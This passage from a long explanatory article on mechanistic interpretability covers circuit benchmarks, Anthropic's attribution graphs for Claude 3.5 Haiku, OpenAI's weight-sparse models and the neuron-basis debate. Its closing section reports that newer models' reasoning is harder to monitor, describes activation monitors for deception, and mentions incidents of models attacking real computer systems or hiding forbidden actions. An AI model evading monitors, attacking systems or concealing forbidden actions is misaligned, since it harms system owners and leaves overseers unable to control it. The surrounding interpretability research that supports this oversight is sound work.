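A circuit that preserves behaviour well can also contain many wrong connections. Subnetwork Probing scored 0.95 on a behaviour measure where 1 is a perfect match, almost as high as ACDC, although half of the connections it kept were wrong when its circuit was the same size as the true one. Tan and colleagues trained a program to recognise true connections, using networks with known circuits. It found them about as well as Subnetwork Probing, but its circuits preserved behaviour less well, scoring 0.82.

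These benchmarks also have limits. The 16 networks have between 110 and 1,520 connections, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small, and each performs a single task. The InterpBench networks are also less varied than their number suggests. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of them because they had the same circuits as eight others.

After finding the right connections, researchers still have to work out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* gave AI agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits and asked them to assign each of 163 components to one of five types of role. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 79 per cent of the time, while always choosing the most common type would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The agents' written descriptions of what each component did were weaker, with the best averaging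 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The stronger models usually proposed a hypothesis that fitted their observations, then failed to test it properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52 per cent of its code ran. In a separate trial on a larger language model's circuit for adding three numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro misdescribed seven of ten components, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

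### Which differences matter

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity can't decide between the two placements in P and R either, because they are the same size.

Testing on new inputs works better, as the failure on new names shows, but it needs inputs that the explanation hasn't already been fitted to. XOR has only four inputs, apart from variations with small amounts of noise. Checking the parts that an explanation leaves out works even for XOR, since swapping R's activation once shows that the account naming only P is incomplete.

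Some researchers argue that having several explanations doesn't matter if they all predict what a network will do and allow people to control it. The best evidence for this view comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues' *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the input contains A B C D, later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare words, three times for each condition, and found 75 circuits.

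The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which could mean that the models used different methods for them. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance, and the researchers could swap internal values between common and rare words without spoiling the copying. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference. This strongly supports treating those 75 circuits as versions of one explanation, at least for differences between whole components.

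Makou and colleagues reached that result only with a strict test, which kept just the connections that the search had selected. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, a circuit's accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. This looser test made the circuits look better than they were and hid the differences between them.

The relaxed view is therefore right when the explanations make the same predictions about interventions, including interventions on parts that only one of them mentions. The P and R explanations don't meet this condition, so the difference between them matters.

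An explanation can also pass several ordinary checks and still be wrong about a component's role. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to rephrased and new questions. These results fit the explanation that the neurons hold information about capitals, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't have determined which city the model named.

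Yavuz then used two-step questions. In one, the model answers "Scar" after working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made three small models prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across the three models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. In those 17 cases, the 12 neurons are enough to change the answer, but not all of them are needed.

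A claim that some small set of components is enough stays true however many such sets there are. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism only if the results differ measurably from those that any mechanism contradicting the claim would produce. They tested claims that a set of components, no larger than a given size, carries the answer, meaning that replacing the set's activations with those from another input usually changes the answer to match that input. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, they established 220 of 223 claims about circuits.

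A claim about which units carry the answer holds only for the network in which someone has tested it. In one study, researchers trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, and all 30 learned to do so perfectly. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The number of experiments needed depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold for "usually". If the best set's success rate is only just above that threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of experiments.

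## Larger language models: two ways to obtain a readable wiring diagram

A commercial language model has far too many units for researchers to remove them in every combination, so they need a wiring diagram to choose which combinations to try, as biologists did with the worm. The model's weights are a complete diagram, but almost unreadable. In 2025 researchers published two ways to get a more readable one. A group at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a partial substitute for an existing model out of components that people can label. A group at OpenAI trained new models that have very few connections.

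### Why the raw weights are hard to read

A diagram is easiest to read when each part has one job, but the units of a network often seem to have several. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) recounts the famous case of a unit in an image classifier that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so training spreads each concept over many units and each unit ends up involved in many concepts. Removing such a unit may disturb several unrelated abilities.

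The connections are a separate difficulty, because nearly every component can affect every later one through the running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. To calculate how strongly one component directly affects a later one, a researcher multiplies each number the earlier one adds by the corresponding weight with which the later one responds, then sums the products. The result is rarely zero, even when the two components are unrelated.

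For example, suppose the running sum had only two numbers and the model had to represent three things: French text, baseball and computer code. It could use the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far away from one another as possible. A later component that detects baseball with the weights (−0.5, 0.87) would respond to the French pattern with 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. French would therefore seem to suppress baseball in the wiring diagram, but only because three patterns have to share two numbers.

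In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call connections of this kind interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. They note that the problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect set of components. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections between components that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model to study such connections, scoring each one by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. A wiring diagram alone doesn't show these effects, because a strong connection looks the same whether or not it ever carries a signal.

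### A substitute made of learned features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a much larger set of artificial components called features. They built on earlier work such as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A feature takes its input from the running sum at one layer and stays at zero unless that input passes a threshold. When active, it contributes to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. Training adjusts the features to match the original layers' outputs closely while keeping few features active.

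The researchers did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Haiku's substitute has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token. Because so few are active at once, many respond to something a person can name. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which words it makes more likely, so a label combines signal tracing with some information from the wiring.

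The substitute only approximates the original model. For Haiku, the features reconstructed the layers' outputs with an average error of 21.7 per cent. The substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test passages. The test left out the easiest cases by including only passages where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

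To study a single prompt, the researchers close the remaining gap artificially:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record what every layer produces.
2. They add an "error node" wherever the features fall short, which supplies exactly the missing amount. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but with them the substitute gives the same output as the original.
3. They fix the attention heads' choice of positions, and the rescaling steps, at the values from that run.
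4. They calculate how much each active feature, error node and word of the prompt contributes to each later feature and to the answer.

After step 3, contributions simply add up. The contribution of one feature to another is

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

and a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 6 × 0.5 = 3 from a feature for Dallas, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature for the word "state", and 0.7 from an error node. The total is 4.5, and Dallas supplied two thirds of it. The weight covers every fixed route between the two features, including routes through attention heads that carry information from one word to another.

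The result is a wiring diagram for one prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. It avoids much of the interference because it includes only features that are active on that prompt. Even so, a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the answer. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The measure here is completeness, roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the trade-off was:

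| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter score counts only the influence on the answer that starts at the words of the prompt, not at error nodes. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, before pruning, completeness was 0.80 and the stricter score was 0.61. About two fifths of the influence on the answer therefore started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

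Finally, the researchers merge features with similar roles by hand. In the acronym diagram, for example, they combine three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts into a single box, because only the word's first letter matters there.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by way of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

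The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" fed a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both fed a third group, "say Austin". The shortcut did not depend on Texas.

The graph describes the substitute, and a substitute can match a model's activations without working the same way. Similarly, several explanations of a small network can pass the same tests. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time and measured how the other groups and the answer changed. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other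 state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features nearly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, where the answer is Sacramento, and found the matching features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas".

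Recording only whether the answer survived each suppression would have shown that it depended on the suppressed groups, but not their order or what each one carried, as with the stages of the radio. The wrong answers add some information, because other state capitals suggest that the model had lost track of the state but not the question. The graph showed the order and the two separate routes, and identified which features to swap. The swap is the best evidence for the role of the Texas features, since the answer changed to match the state the researchers inserted.

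Suppression here means forcing features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, rather than simply removing them by setting them to zero. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for GPT-2 small, this may insert a false signal as well as remove a true one, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Lindsey and colleagues also hold the early layers at the values that the intervention implies, which guarantees that features in those layers will agree with the graph, so they treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important test.

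Their study of rhyme shows that where an experimenter intervenes in the text can matter as much as which component they change. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", first at the line break and then at other positions. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. An experimenter who intervened only just before the last word would have found no effect and could have concluded that the features played no part in the rhyme. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

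### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a better test of the labels because a researcher can check a feature on every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 problems. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the total. The paths met near the end, where "ends in 5" and "about 92" together gave 95.

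The interventions matched the graph on which part of the answer each path controls, but the graph did not predict the exact wrong answers. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate largely intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2.

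The wiring also explains why the last-digit path needs an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature received the two numbers directly and was active for every pair that adds up to 5. Write g(a) for what the first number contributes and h(b) for what the second contributes. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

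If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. An investigator can therefore show by arithmetic, without removing anything, that no feature can detect a sum in one step. Haiku's substitute has features for particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9, and these feed later features for the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues also report that when they labelled features only from passages of text, they mistook a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. The passages fit both descriptions, and only the full set of addition problems distinguished them. They expect this kind of error to be worse for subjects such as harmful requests, where nobody can list every input.

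### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from holding attention patterns fixed. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" feeds the answer, but not why the model drew from that word, which is what needs explaining. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. For GPT-2 small's names task, such a graph would show "Mary" feeding the output but omit the role of the S-Inhibition Heads.

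Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed during their interventions. Much of the self-repair in GPT-2 small came from backup heads that attended more to "Mary" after the main heads were removed. Experiments with fixed attention can't reveal that kind of response, so they may overstate how much the model relies on the suppressed features.

When Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source because almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. Graphs also omit features that are inactive because something has suppressed them. For example, features for familiar names switch off Haiku's features for being unable to answer. Explaining why the model answers when it shouldn't requires knowing what suppressed those features, and the researchers had to find this by comparing prompts about real and invented people.

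The substitute can also leave out part of a mechanism. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show how the Copenhagen features and a group of Denmark features reinforce each other. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the graph misdescribes it.

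Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict interventions in general. Across pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. One layer after a disturbance, the substitute and original models had changed in similar directions (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers usually disturbed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, so their successful checks are much stronger evidence for a graph's outline than for its individual connections.

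### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make a more basic criticism of substitutes: the resulting circuits may partly reflect the chosen features instead of the model. They changed the model itself so that its weights would be readable.

The researchers trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit in such a model connects to only a few of the numbers in the running sum, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many places. The researchers could also make the model wider without adding nonzero weights, which gave each concept more room.

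They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each task by removal, they gave every node (a unit, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a component takes from or adds to the running sum) an on-off switch. A training procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task to a fixed standard, with every other node frozen at its average value over the training text.

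Circuits found this way were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuits were sufficient by construction. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers removed only a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance, so the remaining parts could not make up for the loss.

### Reading one circuit connection by connection

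The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Python accepts either kind of quotation mark, but a string must end with the kind it began with. The circuit works like this:

1. The opening mark feeds two units in the first feed-forward layer. One becomes active for either kind of mark and adds a positive number to position 985 of the running sum. The other adds a positive number to position 460 for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
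2. An attention head in layer 10 uses position 985 as its key, the value that determines which words it draws from. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so it draws from the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the value at position 460. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

| | String opened with a double mark | String opened with a single mark |
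|---|---|---|
| Position 985, "there is a mark here" | Positive | Positive |
| Position 460, "which kind" | Positive | Negative |
| What the head copies to the end | Positive | Negative |
| Closing mark | Double | Single |

Removal experiments alone would not have distinguished the two units, because removing either one takes away most of the model's basis for choosing. Without the first, the head can't find the opening mark, and without the second, it finds the mark but gets no information about its kind. The activations distinguish the units, because only the second changes sign with the kind of mark. The wiring shows how the head uses each one, since the first unit's output reaches it as a key and the second's as a value.

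The four main components (the two units and the head's key and value channels) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have worked out this circuit from the weights, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the others. A circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven channels with 100 connections, and the main channels of a circuit that counts brackets have 283. The researchers left another 59 components out of their account of the bracket circuit, and these add 1,217 connections. In practice, they found every circuit by removing components, then used the connections to explain how it worked.

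### A prediction from the bracket circuit

In the bracket task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. In the wiring diagram, an "open bracket" signal feeds an attention head in layer 2. The head's weights make it draw almost equally from every earlier position, so its output is the average of the signal over the text so far. A head in layer 4 promotes the double bracket only when this average exceeds a threshold.

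In a made-up example of this method's weakness, the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model treats a list as nested if the average exceeds 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, and the model treats it as flat. If an earlier comment in the code contains a stray opening bracket, a flat list's average might include two opening brackets in 12 tokens. The average would then be 0.17, and the model would treat the list as nested.

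Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the full model, with nothing removed, and both worked. Lengthening the list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. As with the extra sentence that misled GPT-2 small about names, these results are strong evidence for the explanation because it predicted a particular mistake before the researchers had observed it. Removing the layer 2 head would have shown that the model needs it to recognise a nested list, but not that the head takes an average.

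### What few connections cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect them ever to match the best models. At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

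The interpreted circuits are also a favourable sample, because the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple. They explained each one by hand, which took about a day's work. In harder tasks, many nodes still had several roles. The researchers also consider replacing nodes with averages to be an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

To connect this work to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then switched the sparse model's value for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a value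 that indicates whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. The tests show that the dense model has something corresponding to the sparse model's signals, but not that it calculates them through the same connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It tests whether a person can explain individual nonzero weights in two sparse models, one trained on code and the other on simple stories, with ordinary dense models for comparison. A substantial share of the sparse models' nonzero weights could be explained this way, a far larger share than in the dense models. The zeros need no explanation, so a large part of a sparse model's wiring diagram is readable. A weight may still contribute differently to several circuits, so an explanation that fits one task can be incomplete.

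### Circuit tracing after 2025

Other groups can now make graphs like Anthropic's. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library for making them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, have published replications and extensions.

Much of the later work concerns attention. In 2025 Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic began to explain why an attention head draws information from a given position. They scored pairs of features, one at the position receiving the information and one at the position supplying it. Gao and colleagues object that this calculation usually spreads credit over many heads, so the resulting circuits are rarely simple.

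In November 2026, nuppal's *Tracing Feature Circuits* trained separate substitutes for the three main parts of GPT-2: the queries and keys that determine which positions an attention head reads from, the values that it copies, and the feed-forward layers. A head's score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query and a key, so when both are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. With 15 active features on each side, one head has 225 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues had predicted that this growth in the number of pairs would be the main drawback of explaining attention this way.

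The wiring between features may also help researchers choose where to intervene. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later features predict whether forcing it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary.

### Are single units readable after all?

The strongest challenge to learned features came in October and November 2026 from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The unit that responded to cats and cars also responded to fox faces and V-shaped flames, so he thinks it detects a pointed shape they all share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B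 that nearly 90 per cent of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own units instead of a substitute.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested part of this by removal. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of unit activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each unit and what its output affects, and found that most units have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. AI agents wrote a description of each unit, and a second model used these descriptions to tell passages where the unit is active from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, which is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they removed the unit and substituted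 activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what units add to the running sum. One unit in Llama 3.1 adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In their sample, a unit added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, so removing units one at a time would miss most of those involved.

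Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he thought its standard for what counts as a single job was too loose. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, applied the 2.9 per cent test to 23 open models. The share of units that a model needs for each token falls as models get larger, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has many more units, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token.

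This debate is mainly about what to put in the boxes of a wiring diagram. Even if every unit had one clear role, the running sum would still connect each one to nearly all later units, and many of those connections would be interference. Tigges and colleagues, like Anthropic, handle this by working out which connections matter on particular texts. Using units as the boxes would remove the worry that the substitute works differently from the model, but it would not by itself produce a diagram that holds for every input.

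### The laboratories' priorities

The laboratories behind much of this research have become less committed to complete diagrams. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. Gao and colleagues, writing a few weeks earlier, still hoped to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also suggested an alternative that would take less compute, which was to train a sparse model to match a leading one only on a narrow subject, such as deception.

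Anthropic's change is the most striking, because its team had made circuit tracing central to its work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned to work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

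He gives practical reasons for this. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but newer models can do more without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. It also investigates what led to incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

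A monitor that reads activations is a form of signal tracing. It can run on a large model without a complete wiring diagram, so it suits a team that needs results within months. But detecting a "deception" signal inside a model doesn't show that the signal influenced what the model did. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a system still has to change the suspected signal and see whether the behaviour changes.
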